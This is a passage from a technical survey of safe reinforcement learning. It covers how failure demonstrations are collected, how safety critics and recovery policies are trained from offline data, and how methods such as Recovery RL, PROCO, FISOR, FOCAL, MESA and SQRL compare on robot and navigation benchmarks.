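The most direct way to collect demonstrations of unsafe behaviour is to fail on purpose where failure does little harm. Pham and colleagues cite a 2017 project by Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta that crashed a drone into surrounding objects to learn which directions were safe to fly in. Thananjeyan and colleagues collected demonstrations for Recovery RL in two ways. In the navigation tasks, they placed the agent at random positions and steered it towards the nearest obstacle. In the object-extraction tasks, a gripper has to lift a red block without toppling any block, defined as tilting it by at least 15 degrees. They used a simple controller to guide the gripper towards the red block, then added random noise to its commands once it was close enough to make toppling likely.

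| Task | Recorded steps | Steps in violation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, first layout | 8,000 | 455 | 5.7% |
| Navigation, second layout | 8,000 | 778 | 9.7% |
| Maze | 10,000 | 1,163 | 11.6% |
| Maze seen through a camera | 20,000 | 3,466 | 17.3% |
| Lifting a block | 20,000 | 363 | 1.8% |
| Lifting a block near a moving arm | 20,000 | 896 | 4.5% |
| Physical surgical robot | 6,000 | 649 | 10.8% |

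Steering at an obstacle produces violations much faster than adding noise near a block. But the noisy runs probably contain more near misses, because the gripper often gets close without toppling anything.

The method needed hundreds of recorded violations even on the surgical robot, which has delicate arms. In the first experiment, the obstacles were 3D-printed parts. In a second experiment on the same robot, the obstacle was an invisible zone that the tip of the arm had to stay out of, so the arm could fail without touching anything. A virtual obstacle works for any constraint on position, but a robot can't learn from it what makes a glass break.

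The recorded runs can come from a different task than the one the agent will later learn. Training a risk critic requires only the state, the action, the next state and the failure label, so data from a robot that knocked over cartons while stacking them is useful when it learns to take one out of the fridge. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest reusing data this way, but their experiments used the purpose-built controllers.

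Slowing the robot down makes each crash less damaging but changes what can be learned from it. At speed 1, the braking car needs no free cells to stop, so every state before a crash is recoverable. Slow crashes therefore show where the wall is but contain no dead ends. The dead ends at speed 4 have to come from faster runs or from a simulator. Simulated crashes do no damage, but if the simulator's brakes are stronger than the real ones, some dead ends look recoverable.

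Using accident logs causes no new damage, since the failures have already happened. However, people seldom file a report when nothing broke, so the logs are likely to leave out near misses. They also record the mistakes of whoever was in control, and a learning agent may make different ones.

Another option is to train a second program to disturb the agent as harmfully as possible. Pham and colleagues mention this option but prefer a variety of ordinary failures. The agent can learn that an action leads into a wall without seeing the hardest possible impact.

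### Near misses and recoveries

Thananjeyan and colleagues recommend trajectories that violate the constraint in different ways. Even varied crashes are not enough on their own. Suppose every recorded driver holds a speed of 4 until the car hits the wall. The data then show the outcome of holding that speed from (4,10), (4,6) and (4,2), but not the outcome of braking, so the critic's score for braking is a guess. Adding one run in which the driver brakes in (4,6) and stops at the wall, and another in which the driver brakes in (4,5) and hits it, would locate the boundary of the dead ends at this speed.

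Demonstrations of recovery can also train a recovery policy. Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Aware RL*, recorded three separate sets of demonstrations for a robot arm. The first shows the task, the second shows the arm avoiding or escaping from near-failures, and the third shows sequences that end in failure. The recovery policy learns only from the second set, while a model that predicts failures a few steps ahead learns from the first and third. In three tasks on a real arm, such as pushing fragile objects without hitting a wall, the method reduced failures that required human intervention by 73% on average and improved task performance by 11%. These figures are for the whole method, so they don't show how much separating the data contributed.

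However, there is good reason to keep the sets apart, because a policy that learns from both in the same way may pick up unsafe habits or become too cautious. *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) distinguishes steps in successful runs, which show the robot what to do, from steps in collisions, which mainly show it where not to go.

Recoveries are hard to record on a physical machine because each one has to start close to a failure. If the designer can't reset the machine to such a state, Pham and colleagues suggest replaying the recorded actions that led there. This requires an environment that responds the same way each time.

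### How many demonstrations an agent needs

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* (Quessy, Richardson and East, 2025) studies how the amount of data affects an agent that plans its movements from small camera images. The agent starts with some demonstrations that reach the goal and others that deliberately violate the constraint. It uses them to learn a model of the environment's dynamics, a classifier of the failure set and a "safe set".

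This safe set is much narrower than the set of recoverable states. It contains the states on successful runs and, with less confidence, those that lead to them. The network's target for a state is 1 if the state lies on a successful run. Otherwise it is 0.3 times the score of the next state, so a state two steps away from a successful run scores 0.09. The agent plans five steps ahead and accepts a plan only if the estimated probability of ending in the safe set is at least 20% and the estimated probability of a violation stays at or below 20% along the way.

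In the simplest of the three test tasks, the agent had to move around a block by controlling its velocity. It earned no reward with fewer than 125 demonstrations. The second task, moving through a pipe between two chambers, needed at least 50 demonstrations. In the third, the agent again had to move around a block, but it controlled its acceleration and couldn't observe its velocity. It didn't learn this task reliably with any number of demonstrations tested.

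An agent with too few demonstrations often fails to reach the goal, and each failed run adds states that don't belong to a successful run. This shrinks the safe set, which leaves fewer acceptable plans and makes the next run less likely to succeed. After 50 updates in the first task, the safe set had practically disappeared and the agent stayed at its starting position.

The remedy, *optimistic forgetting*, deletes recent failures to reach the goal from the training data. If the return of the last 25 episodes falls below a minimum, set to 0.5 on a normalised scale in the experiments, the program drops them. The agent then needed only 25 demonstrations to learn the first task, and it learned the third with 125. Quessy and colleagues did not tune the number of episodes or the minimum return, and they expect that better values exist. The method does need some successful demonstrations.

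Optimistic forgetting has a drawback for safety, because deleting episodes also deletes any collisions with the block that happened in them. Intrinsic Fear stores old failures so that the agent can't forget them. Quessy and colleagues plot the return but not the number of collisions, so their results show that the agent explores more, but not whether it explores more safely. A designer could keep the collisions to train the classifier of the failure set and delete the episodes only from the data for the safe set.

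The figure of 125 demonstrations is also a poor guide to how much data other methods need. Recovery RL doesn't need successful runs to train its critic, and it still performed well on the block-lifting task with only 1,000 recorded steps.

### Hand-designed or learned demonstrations

Quessy and colleagues also compared three ways of producing the data for the first task, this time giving the agent its position instead of an image. Each dataset had 200 demonstrations, half of them violations.

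| Dataset | Runs that hit the block | Runs that reach the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed | Simple controller | Simple controller |
| Semi-supervised | Simple controller | Policy trained by reinforcement learning |
| Unsupervised | Learned skills | Learned skills |

To produce a violation, the simple controller moves towards a random position for 15 steps and then heads for the centre of the block. The random detour makes the controller approach the block from different directions. The unsupervised method trains one policy to carry out four distinguishable behaviours, called skills. It then starts these skills from random positions and keeps the runs that hit the block. For the other half of the data, it uses a skill that reaches the goal.

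The agent learned fastest from the hand-designed data. The learned policies had trouble stopping at the goal, so their demonstrations showed its location less precisely. But after 50 episodes of further learning, the agent with unsupervised data had a larger safe set. Quessy and colleagues conclude that varied data help an agent extend its exploration safely. They base this on a visual comparison of the learned maps in one simple task, and again report no collision counts.

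Quessy and colleagues also had to reward the unsupervised method's policy for reaching the goal and penalise it for hitting the block, because otherwise it got stuck at the block. Training took 4 million steps, during which a physical robot would crash many times. In the task with acceleration control, the method found no useful way to the goal in a reasonable time. For a task this simple, it is easier to write a controller that drives into the block than to train this method.

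### When the data contain almost no failures

Sometimes nobody is willing to let a robot fail even once, so a supervisor stops it just before a collision. The recording then ends in a state that is still safe but may already be a dead end. If a supervisor catches the car by hand in (4,2), that state enters the data with the same label as (4,60). Treating every unfamiliar state as unsafe doesn't solve this, because (4,2) is now familiar.

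Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, fill the gap with a written description of the danger and a simulation of what would have happened next. Their method, PROCO, has five steps:

1. Seven neural networks learn from the safe data to predict the next state. The program keeps the five that are most accurate on held-out data.
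2. A large language model receives a description of the observations and of the safety constraint. It writes a short Python function that labels an observation 1 if it is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. The instructions ask it to be cautious and to include states that are close to a violation.
3. The program checks this function on at most 100 real unsafe transitions, all of which it should label unsafe. The function should also label between 10% and 30% of the safe data unsafe. If it fails either check, the language model gets the result and tries again, up to 10 times.
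4. Starting from recorded states, the program simulates the policy's actions with some added noise. It keeps only the simulated runs that the function labels unsafe, and it also relabels the recorded data with the function.
5. A worst-case critic learns from both sets of data, and an existing algorithm uses its scores to train a policy. The policy itself and the estimates of reward learn only from the recorded data.

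In one task, a robot pushes a box and must stay at least 0.3 metres away from hazards and avoid touching pillars. The language model's first function flagged hazards within 0.30 metres and pillars within 0.45 metres, which covered only 2% of the safe data. After feedback, the model raised the limits to 0.60 and 0.75 metres, which covered 40%. The final version used 0.45 and 0.60 metres.

The real unsafe transitions can reveal problems that the description doesn't mention. In another task, a walking robot had to stay below a speed of 2.34. The first function flagged speeds within 5% of the limit but missed 2 of the 100 unsafe examples, because the observation contains only the speed at the end of each step and the robot can briefly move faster during the step. A margin of 10% still missed one example, so the language model raised it to 15%.

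### Why the cost function is cautious

The simulation becomes less reliable with every step, so Xue and colleagues want it to reach an unsafe state in few steps. In the dead end (4,5), the car hits the wall after three steps of braking. If the function labels every state with fewer than 3 free cells as unsafe, one simulated step is enough, because braking leads to (3,2), holding to (4,1) and accelerating to (5,0). But the car now has to stop with 3 cells to spare, so the critic is more conservative and also rejects (4,6), (4,7) and (4,8), even though the car could have stopped safely from them.

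To allow for errors in the predictions, the critic takes the worst next state that any of the five networks predicts:

Q(s,a) = (1 − γ) · h(s) + γ · max( h(s), max over networks of min Q(s′,a′) )

Apart from the maximum over networks, this is Fisac and colleagues' discounted update for the margin h.

Xue and colleagues prove that this critic gives every action in a dead end a positive score if three conditions hold. Failure must follow within H steps whatever the agent does, at least one of the networks must predict the next state exactly for every state and action, and the discount factor must be high enough that a failure H steps away still makes the score positive. The proof relies on simulating every combination of networks for H steps, whereas the experiments simulate only one step. With five networks and five steps, the full simulation would produce 3,125 possible futures for each sequence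 of actions.

Learned models are never exact, so a second theorem allows for an error δ at each step. For a failure that is certain after t steps, and with h equal to −1 for safe states and +1 for unsafe ones, its lower bound on the score is

Q ≥ 2γ^t − 1 − 2δ · t · γ^t

where δ is the average gap between the predicted and real probabilities of the next state. (Xue and colleagues measure the gap by the KL divergence, for which the bound would need a square root of δ.) With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.76 for a failure 2 steps away but −0.10 for one 10 steps away. In the second case, the theorem no longer guarantees that the critic recognises the dead end.

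### Results and remaining risks

Xue and colleagues tested PROCO on 17 simulated navigation and speed-limit tasks. They removed all unsafe steps from existing datasets and set aside 100 unsafe transitions per task to check the cost function. They then added PROCO to three existing algorithms, including FISOR, the method by Zheng and colleagues that pursues reward only in recoverable states. The table shows averages over all tasks. Reward is scaled so that 0 is the lowest return in the data and 1 is the highest. A task counts as safe if the cost is at most 1.

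| Algorithm | Reward | Cost | Safe tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSPC | 0.38 | 6.99 | 2 of 17 |
| LSPC with PROCO | 0.19 | 1.44 | 8 of 17 |
| CAPS | 0.38 | 4.96 | 1 of 17 |
| CAPS with PROCO | 0.11 | 0.69 | 12 of 17 |
| FISOR | 0.50 | 10.70 | 0 of 17 |
| FISOR with PROCO | 0.14 | 0.60 | 15 of 17 |

The improvement in safety is large, but so is the loss of reward. In three of the four tasks where the robot has to press buttons, FISOR with PROCO earned a reward of about 0, so part of its safety comes from doing very little. The costs in the table are also divided by 10, so an agent labelled "safe" can still incur a cost of 10 per episode, although the stated goal is zero.

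PROCO remained useful when some failures were available. With 10% of the original unsafe data included, FISOR's average cost was still about 7, compared with about 0.7 for PROCO. The choice between them became a trade-off between reward and safety only when all of the unsafe data was included.

The full method had an average cost of 0.60. This rose to 1.27 without the simulation, 1.45 without any checks of the cost function, and 1.51 without the instruction to be cautious. The version without checks uses no real failures and was safe in 8 of the 17 tasks, which is still far better than FISOR alone. Simulating five steps instead of one raised the average cost to 4.41, almost entirely because of the navigation tasks, where the dynamics are harder to predict.

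A third theorem is that PROCO can't make an algorithm less safe by underestimating danger, however inaccurate the simulation is, because each recorded state's danger score either doesn't fall or stays positive. But a policy can become less safe for other reasons, and the cost rose when PROCO was added in 3 of the 51 combinations of task and algorithm. For example, LSPC's cost in the walking task rose from 0 to 2.08.

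The tests were also easier than some real applications. The recordings came from agents that had violated the constraints, so they probably included many states close to the boundary even after the unsafe steps were removed. A careful human operator would stay further from the boundary, and networks trained on the operator's recordings would have to predict movements unlike any in their data. The 10% to 30% rule would then make the cost function reject states far from any hazard.

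PROCO also can't use a constraint that depends on something missing from the observations, and it doesn't yet work with camera images. Xue and colleagues warn that the language model can make mistakes despite the checks, and note that a human expert could write the function instead. Either way, the function can only cover hazards identified when it was written. If the description omits a hazard and none of the 100 unsafe transitions involves it, the function can pass both checks while labelling that hazard safe.

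## Pre-training the critic and the recovery policy on offline data

Recorded failures can protect the agent only if it learns from them before it starts to act. Recovery RL and its successors pre-train both the safety critic and the recovery policy on stored data alone.

### The procedure

1. The program loads the recorded transitions and their failure labels.
2. It trains the critic on random batches of these transitions, using the risk loss described earlier.
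3. It trains the recovery policy π_rec to choose actions with low risk scores, by minimising Q(s, π_rec(s)).
4. When the agent starts on its task, the program either keeps updating both or freezes them.

Thananjeyan and colleagues alternate between steps 2 and 3 for 10,000 steps, updating the critic and then the recovery policy on each batch. Their recovery policy always gives the same action in the same state, because it is not supposed to explore. In a second version, the program learns to predict the next state and plans a sequence of actions with the lowest total risk score. The planner did much better in the two block-lifting tasks. Thananjeyan and colleagues suspect that it is less affected by errors in the critic.

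They also removed parts of the method one at a time in the simpler block-lifting task. The agent performed far worse without pre-training, but its performance dropped much less when it kept pre-training and skipped the later updates. Pre-training on 1,000 recorded transitions instead of the usual 20,000 was enough, but performance got significantly worse with fewer than 1,000. A random sample of 1,000 would contain only about 18 violations. They removed pre-training from the critic and the recovery policy together, so the experiment doesn't show which needs it more.

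Whether to freeze the critic depends partly on whose behaviour it evaluates. Recovery RL's critic evaluates the task policy and the recovery policy acting together, so its scores become outdated as the task policy improves. In the dead-end method of Zhang and colleagues, the critic evaluates only the recovery policy, which doesn't depend on the task. Zhang and colleagues freeze both the critic and the recovery policy so that the filter's rule for replacing actions stays fixed while the task policy learns, but the agent then can't correct any errors left from pre-training.

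### Errors on actions missing from the data

The critic's target for a recorded step includes its own score for a next action a′, and that score is a guess if the data contains no example of a′.

Suppose every recorded driver holds a speed of 4 until the car crashes, and the critic has to learn the risk under the safest policy. Holding the speed in (4,2) leads to a crash in the data, so it scores 0.9. Braking in (4,2) also ends in the wall and should score 0.9, but no driver tried it. If the network gives it 0.3, the minimum over actions is 0.3. The update then gives holding in (4,6) a score of 0.9 · 0.3 = 0.27 instead of 0.81. With a risk threshold of 0.5, the filter would let the car hold its speed and enter a state where it can't avoid a crash.

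Taking the minimum makes such errors likely because it selects the action with the lowest score. If each of ten unrecorded actions has an independent 10% chance of being scored too low, there is a 65% chance that at least one is. An agent that learns by acting would eventually try the underrated action and discover the error. In offline training, nothing corrects the error, and further updates spread it to earlier states. Zheng and colleagues warn that the result can be a severe underestimate of the danger.

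Unseen actions can also make a critic too cautious. Zhang and colleagues trained a critic for the safest policy without protecting it against unseen actions. Their agent often handed control to the recovery policy and earned little reward, which they attribute to those actions. In such training, a′ comes from a learned recovery policy that may not find the lowest score, so both overestimates and underestimates can enter the target.

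### Learning only from recorded actions

Both Zhang and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues adapt a technique from implicit Q-learning, an algorithm for learning from recorded data. A second network, V(s), estimates a low risk score among the actions recorded in state s, and takes the place of the minimum. For a risk critic, the two losses are:

- loss for V = |τ − 1(u > 0)| · u², where u = Q(s,a) − V(s)
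- loss for Q = ( Q(s,a) − [c + (1 − c) · γ · V(s′)] )²

The term 1(u > 0) equals 1 if the recorded action's score is above V, and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0.9, an error counts nine times as much when V is too high as when it is too low, which pulls V towards the lowest recorded scores. The resulting V is a lopsided average called an *expectile*. Neither loss uses the score of an unrecorded action.

In (4,6), braking scores 0 and holding scores 0.81. The expectile is 0.08, close to the true minimum of 0, if half of the recorded drivers brake there, but 0.41 if only one in ten does. In the second case, holding in (4,10), which leads to (4,6), scores 0.36 although it is safe. A higher τ reduces this error but makes the estimate depend on fewer examples.

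Zhang and colleagues restrict the critic to recorded actions but let the recovery policy choose any action, because in some states every recorded action leads to a crash and an unrecorded one is the better choice. When they made the recovery policy imitate recorded actions, the agent became unsafe. An unrestricted recovery policy can still pick an action whose score is wrongly low, but this mistake doesn't spread to the critic, because the critic's targets don't depend on that policy.

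The method was tested on five simulated navigation tasks in which any violation ends the episode. The table compares it with Recovery RL and unconstrained SAC, reporting rewards from 500 test episodes and violations during training.

| Task | SAC: reward | SAC: violations | Recovery RL: reward | Recovery RL: violations | Dead-end method: reward | Dead-end method: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
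| Simple, static | 2.8 | 1,642 | 2.8 | 311 | 2.9 | 119 |
| Simple, dynamic | 17.4 | 3,330 | 7.5 | 92 | 20.8 | 86 |
| Point robot | 12.6 | 12,375 | 1.2 | 408 | 14.1 | 236 |
| Car | 16.7 | 14,850 | 1.8 | 1,006 | 15.4 | 786 |
| Four-legged robot | 17.0 | 31,450 | 7.0 | 546 | 7.0 | 706 |

The dead-end method had fewer violations than Recovery RL in four tasks and earned far more reward in three. The two methods differ in whose behaviour the critic evaluates, how they handle unseen actions and whether they freeze the critic, so the table doesn't show how much each change contributed. The table also leaves out the failures in the pre-training data. These data came from 2 million transitions, half from training an unconstrained SAC agent and half from random actions. The program kept only the last 100 steps before each violation. Collecting 2 million transitions this way is reasonable in a simulator,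 but not on a real robot.

### FISOR: learning the whole policy offline

FISOR, the method of Zheng and colleagues, applies the same lopsided loss to a worst-case critic. It uses the discounted reachability update, with V(s′) in place of the minimum over next actions. It then trains a single policy to imitate the recorded actions, with a weight for each:

- In a recoverable state, an action gets weight 0 if the critic rates it as unsafe. Otherwise, its weight grows exponentially with its advantage in reward, which is how much better it is than the state's estimated value.
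- In an unrecoverable state, the weight grows as the worst violation ahead shrinks.

The second rule acts as a recovery policy. Without it, FISOR's average cost in six navigation and pushing tasks rose from 0.5 to 4.1, where 1 is the permitted limit. When Zheng and colleagues replaced the worst-case critic with one for accumulated cost, the estimated unsafe region became much too large, and the average reward in eight tasks fell from about 0.4 to about 0.

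FISOR was the only one of seven methods that stayed within the cost limit in all 26 tasks from DSRL, a benchmark of recorded data for safe reinforcement learning, and it used the same settings throughout. But the swimming robot, for example, earned slightly less reward than the worst run in its data. FISOR also needs failures to learn from, as its high costs in the PROCO tests showed.

### Making unfamiliar states look unsafe

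Another approach is to let the program evaluate unrecorded actions but lower the safety scores of the states they lead to. Tabbara and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, do this for a control barrier function B(s), which is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. Most of the loss fits B to labelled states and to the condition that safety must not fall too fast. The new term is:

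penalty = w · average over recorded safe states of [ T · ln Σ exp( B(s′_v) / T ) ]

For each recorded safe state, the program samples random actions v and uses a learned model to predict the next state s′_v for each action. The bracket is a smooth version of the highest score among these predicted states. Minimising it lowers their scores, the highest ones most. With T = 1 and two predicted states that score 2 and −1, about 95% of the downward push goes to the first. The rest of the loss keeps the scores of recorded safe states high, so mainly unfamiliar states get low scores. The weight w sets how strong this effect is.

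Tabbara and Sibai trained several controllers by different methods and added a safety filter to each. The table shows averages over the controllers. The ordinary barrier is the same network without the penalty.

| Task and measure | No filter | Ordinary barrier | Conservative barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation from images: collisions | 29% | 14% | 1.3% |
| Navigation from images: success | 95% | 60% | 79% |
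| Swimmer: cost | 1.49 | 2.34 | 0.59 |
| Swimmer: reward | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Hopper: cost | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| Hopper: reward | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

In Swimmer, the robot was less safe with the ordinary barrier than with no filter. Tabbara and Sibai suggest that the filtered robot may have moved further from the recorded data in this task. In a simpler navigation task where the agent knew its position, the penalty made no difference, because both barriers prevented every collision.

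FISOR was very safe in the two locomotion tasks, Swimmer and Hopper, with costs of 0.01 and 0.03, but its rewards were only −0.08 and 0.08. The best combination with the conservative barrier had rewards of 0.45 and 0.56 at similar costs. This was largely due to its controller, which was trained to imitate only safe data. Even without a filter, the controller's costs were only 0.12 and 0.03.

In *Estimating Control Barriers from Offline Data*, Yu, Farrell and colleagues (2025) are similarly cautious about labels. They mark the state at a collision as unsafe but leave the nine states before it unlabelled, so they don't have to choose a fear radius. During training, the program labels one of these states as safe only if a learned policy finds an action leading to a state that resembles the labelled data and is rated safe. For example, braking in (4,6) leads to (3,3), from which the car can still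 stop, but if (3,3) is unlike anything in the labelled data, the program labels (4,6) as unsafe.

### Value-guided barriers

Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *V-OCBF*, argue that penalties for unfamiliar states produce barriers that are too cautious, because they follow the distribution of the data and don't consider where the system is heading. V-OCBF instead passes safety information back along the recorded trajectories. If ℓ(s) is a margin that is positive in safe states, such as the number of free cells, the target for B(s) is:

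y = (1 − γ) · ℓ(s) + γ · min( ℓ(s), B(s′) )

This is Fisac and colleagues' reachability update with the sign reversed and the recorded next state s′ in place of the best one. An expectile loss pulls B(s) towards the highest targets in the data, which come from the safest recorded actions. The program needs a dynamics model only afterwards, when the filter computes a safe action.

In the main test, a simulated vehicle had to avoid an obstacle. All three barriers in the table filter the actions of the same imitation policy.

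| Method | Safe episodes | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation alone | 48.9% | 20.5 |
| Ordinary barrier | 92.5% | 44.6 |
| Conservative barrier | 93.6% | 49.7 |
| FISOR | 95.8% | 52.3 |
| V-OCBF | 98.3% | 54.9 |

V-OCBF also had the fewest violations in five simulated locomotion tasks. But the vehicle test only weakly supports the claim that conservative barriers are too cautious. On Tayal and colleagues' measure of the safe set's size, the conservative barrier reached 90.9% and V-OCBF 92.6%.

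They also trained a barrier on next states predicted by a learned model. The share of safe episodes fell to 94.6% and the reward to 46.4, probably because the model had to predict the effects of actions missing from the data. PROCO also relies on a learned model, despite this risk, because its data contain no failures. If the data contain enough failures, training on recorded steps seems better.

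V-OCBF can overestimate safety in random environments because B(s) doesn't take the action as an input, so the loss treats a lucky outcome the same as a good action. Suppose the only recorded action in a state leads to a crash half the time (target −1) and to safety the other half (target 1). The average target is 0, but the expectile for τ = 0.9 is 0.8, which looks safe. Tayal and colleagues chose an expectile over a maximum partly to limit this effect. The action critics in FISOR and the dead-end method avoid it because they average over outcomes before they compare actions.

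### Keeping the policy close to the data

If a critic has learned only from recorded actions, training can also move the policy towards unrecorded actions that the critic wrongly scores as better. *Behaviour regularisation* limits this by penalising the distance between the policy's action and the recorded one.

*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar et al., 2026) combines such a penalty with critics trained much like FISOR's. The margin is −1 in safe states and 25 in violations. With γ = 0.9, this large violation value lets an exact critic detect a dead end up to 30 steps before the crash, compared with 6 steps if a violation counts as 1.

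Their method, FOCAL, trains a network that compresses each recorded action a into a short *latent code* and reconstructs it as â. For each recorded step, it minimises one of two losses:

- in a recoverable state: ‖a − â‖² − λ_r · Q_r(s,â)
- in an unrecoverable state: ‖a − â‖² + λ_h · Q_h(s,â)

Q_r estimates reward, and Q_h estimates the worst future violation. The weights λ_r and λ_h set how strongly each critic influences the action. The program skips unsafe actions recorded in recoverable states. A third term, omitted here, keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution.

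Setting the derivative of the first loss to zero gives â = a + (λ_r/2) · ∇Q_r, where ∇Q_r points in the direction in which the estimated reward rises fastest. The distance between the ideal action and a recorded one is therefore at most λ_r/2 times the critic's steepest slope. The ideal action can still be slightly unsafe, because the first loss doesn't include Q_h.

Errors in the critic also do less damage in FOCAL than in FISOR's weighted imitation. If an action's weight is exp(2A), overestimating the advantage A by 1 makes the action count 7.4 times as much as it should. In FOCAL, the change in the policy grows only in proportion to the error in the critic's slope.

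To choose an action, FOCAL draws 16 random latent codes and turns each into a candidate action. It discards the candidates that the safety critic rates as unsafe and executes the remaining one with the highest estimated reward. If it discards them all, it executes the one with the lowest estimated violation. The codes vary less as the state nears the unsafe boundary, so the agent's actions become more typical.

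Keswani and colleagues tested FOCAL on 26 DSRL tasks, most of which were also used to test FISOR. Each entry gives the average reward and then the average cost, which has a limit of 1.

| Tasks | Imitation | FISOR | FOCAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation and speed limits | 0.49 / 7.67 | 0.33 / 0.39 | 0.47 / 0.39 |
| Running and circling | 0.72 / 10.58 | 0.39 / 0.10 | 0.54 / 0.17 |
| Driving | 0.40 / 3.21 | 0.36 / 0.25 | 0.35 / 0.70 |

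FISOR and FOCAL both stayed within the limit in all 26 tasks. FOCAL earned considerably more reward in the first two groups, but in the driving tasks its cost was nearly three times FISOR's for about the same reward. FOCAL took 1.4 seconds for 1,000 steps of a walking task, while FISOR, which refines each action repeatedly, took about 18 seconds.

Keswani and colleagues point out that the benchmark measures average cost per episode, not whether every state was safe. The limit in the first group is 10, so FOCAL's score of 0.39 means an actual cost of about 4 per episode. A designer who can't accept any violations would need stronger evidence.

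### Transfer to a changed system

Recorded failures become less useful when the machine changes, for example when worn brakes turn some recoverable states into dead ends. Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *MESA*, prepare the critic for such changes with *meta-learning*, which trains a network so that it can adapt quickly to a new task. MESA has three phases:

1. The program collects a dataset of safe and unsafe behaviour from each of several training environments with different dynamics. For each dataset i, it computes what one update would do to the critic's weights ψ, which gives ψ_i = ψ − α∇L_i(ψ). It then changes ψ to lower the sum of the losses L_i(ψ_i).
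2. It adapts the critic with a few updates on a much smaller dataset from the new environment, and trains a recovery policy on the same data.
3. The agent learns its task as in Recovery RL, with further updates to both.

The first phase optimizes the critic's starting weights so that one update produces a good critic for any of the training environments. No single critic can be accurate in all of them at once if the same action is safe with strong brakes and fatal with weak ones.

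Luo and colleagues tested MESA on two navigation tasks, a pole-balancing task with an unfamiliar pole length, and two simulated walking robots with a disabled joint. MESA reduced violations by up to half. The advantage was largest for the robots, where a disabled joint changes which movements are safe. In the navigation tasks, MESA was only slightly better than a critic trained on all the datasets together, probably because safe behaviour there hardly depended on the dynamics.

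MESA still needs failures from the changed system. For one of the robots, the small dataset had 40,000 transitions, including 2,400 in violation. MESA performed almost as well with a quarter of this data, but worse with an eighth. A random quarter would contain about 600 violating steps. The recordings continued after a violation, so these steps are not separate falls, but they are still a lot of unsafe data to collect on a damaged robot.

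### When pessimism becomes conservatism

An agent can reasonably treat an action as dangerous if it knows nothing about it. This pessimism becomes conservatism when the action is safe and the agent keeps refusing it. This often happens because the data contains few or no examples of the action, as with the expectile in (4,6) when few drivers brake.

A critic's pessimism does little lasting harm if the agent can correct it. MESA's critic starts out pessimistic because its data come from reckless behaviour. Luo and colleagues consider this an advantage because the critic prevents early violations and then becomes less strict as it learns from the task policy's own runs. But the critic can correct its errors only if the agent still visits the states where it overestimates the risk. If it rejects every action that leads to those states, the agent collects no new data about them, and the error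 remains even though the critic keeps updating.

Too much pessimism can also cause failures. Suppose every recorded driver holds the speed in (4,6), so holding scores 0.81. If a penalty raises the score of unrecorded actions to 1, braking looks worse than holding, so the recovery policy holds the speed and the car hits the wall. This is another reason to record recoveries as well as crashes.

A designer can look for conservatism by checking how often the recovery policy takes over. Zhang and colleagues added pre-trained critics and recovery policies to finished SAC policies, without further training. Recovery RL's version took over in 42% to 99% of steps, depending on the task, and the dead-end version in 1% to 78%. With the four-legged robot, Recovery RL's version had a violation rate of 0% and a reward of 0.8, compared with 0.2% and 13.3 for the dead-end version. Recovery RL's additional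 interventions there prevented almost no violations and eliminated nearly all of the reward.

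## Using the safety model while the agent learns

A trained safety critic can influence the updates to the task policy, the actions the agent executes, or both. Suppose the task policy proposes holding the speed in (4,6). The critic scores holding at 0.81 and braking at 0, and the risk threshold ε is 0.5. The table compares four ways to use these scores.

| Method | What happens in (4,6) | What happens if every action scores above ε |
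|---|---|---|
| Penalty | The car holds its speed and crashes, and later updates make holding less likely | Training still moves the policy towards lower scores |
| Masking | The program discards holding and picks another of the task policy's actions | The program picks the action with the lowest score |
| Recovery | The recovery policy takes over and brakes | The recovery policy acts anyway |
| Correction | The program executes the permitted action closest to holding, which is braking | The program relaxes the limit |

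If the critic wrongly scores holding at 0.3, none of the four methods prevents the crash. The methods differ more when the critic overestimates the risk or when no action looks safe.

### A weighted penalty

*Lagrangian relaxation* turns the constraint into a penalty with an adjustable weight ν:

maximise E[ reward − ν · (Q(s,a) − ε) ]

The program raises ν while the policy's average risk is above ε and lowers it while the average is below.

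The weight adjusts automatically, but its starting value still matters. Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned it for each task, and the best value ranged from 10 to 5,000. Like any limit on expected cost, the method controls only average risk. A policy that takes an action with a risk of 0.81 in one state out of ten, and no risk in the others, has an average risk of 0.081 and so satisfies a threshold of 0.1.

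Training favours actions with a high reward and a low risk score, so it pushes the policy towards actions that the critic wrongly rates as safe. Overestimates of risk do less lasting harm than in the other methods, because the agent can still occasionally try an action rated too risky, and the result can correct the critic.

### Masking risky actions

SQRL combines a mask with this penalty. The agent first practises an easier task in a setting where failures are acceptable, which trains both the policy and the critic. It then learns a harder task, a phase called fine-tuning:

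1. The program samples several actions from the task policy.
2. It discards those with a risk score above ε.
3. It picks one of the remaining actions at random, favouring those that are more likely under the task policy.
4. If none remain, it executes the sampled action with the lowest score.
5. It updates the task policy with the reward and the weighted penalty, so that the policy proposes fewer actions that the mask would discard.

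In the experiments, the actions chosen in step 4 typically steadied the robot but kept it from earning much more reward in that episode. The mask is also limited to the sampled actions. If the task policy brakes 5% of the time in (4,6), ten samples contain no braking action in 60% of cases. In those cases, even the action with the lowest score leads to a crash.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested SQRL on three simulated tasks. In the first, the agent moves across a plane to a goal while random noise disturbs its steps. It can cross a narrow bridge between two lava pits or take a longer route around them. All the methods they compared learned to reach the goal, but only SQRL was safe while learning, with a fall rate of 1%.

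In the second task, a four-legged robot that had practised walking at 0.3 metres per second had to reach 0.4. During fine-tuning, it fell about 5% of the time with SQRL and roughly three times as often with SAC, the same learning algorithm without a safety critic. SAC's reward also dropped sharply whenever new behaviour made the robot fall, so the robot learned faster with SQRL.

The third task, turning a cube with a five-fingered hand, was harder for SQRL. The hand had practised quarter turns and then had to turn the cube 50% further. SQRL dropped the cube less often than any other method, but SAC performed the task better. The critic was too cautious here, perhaps because it had learned from smaller rotations.

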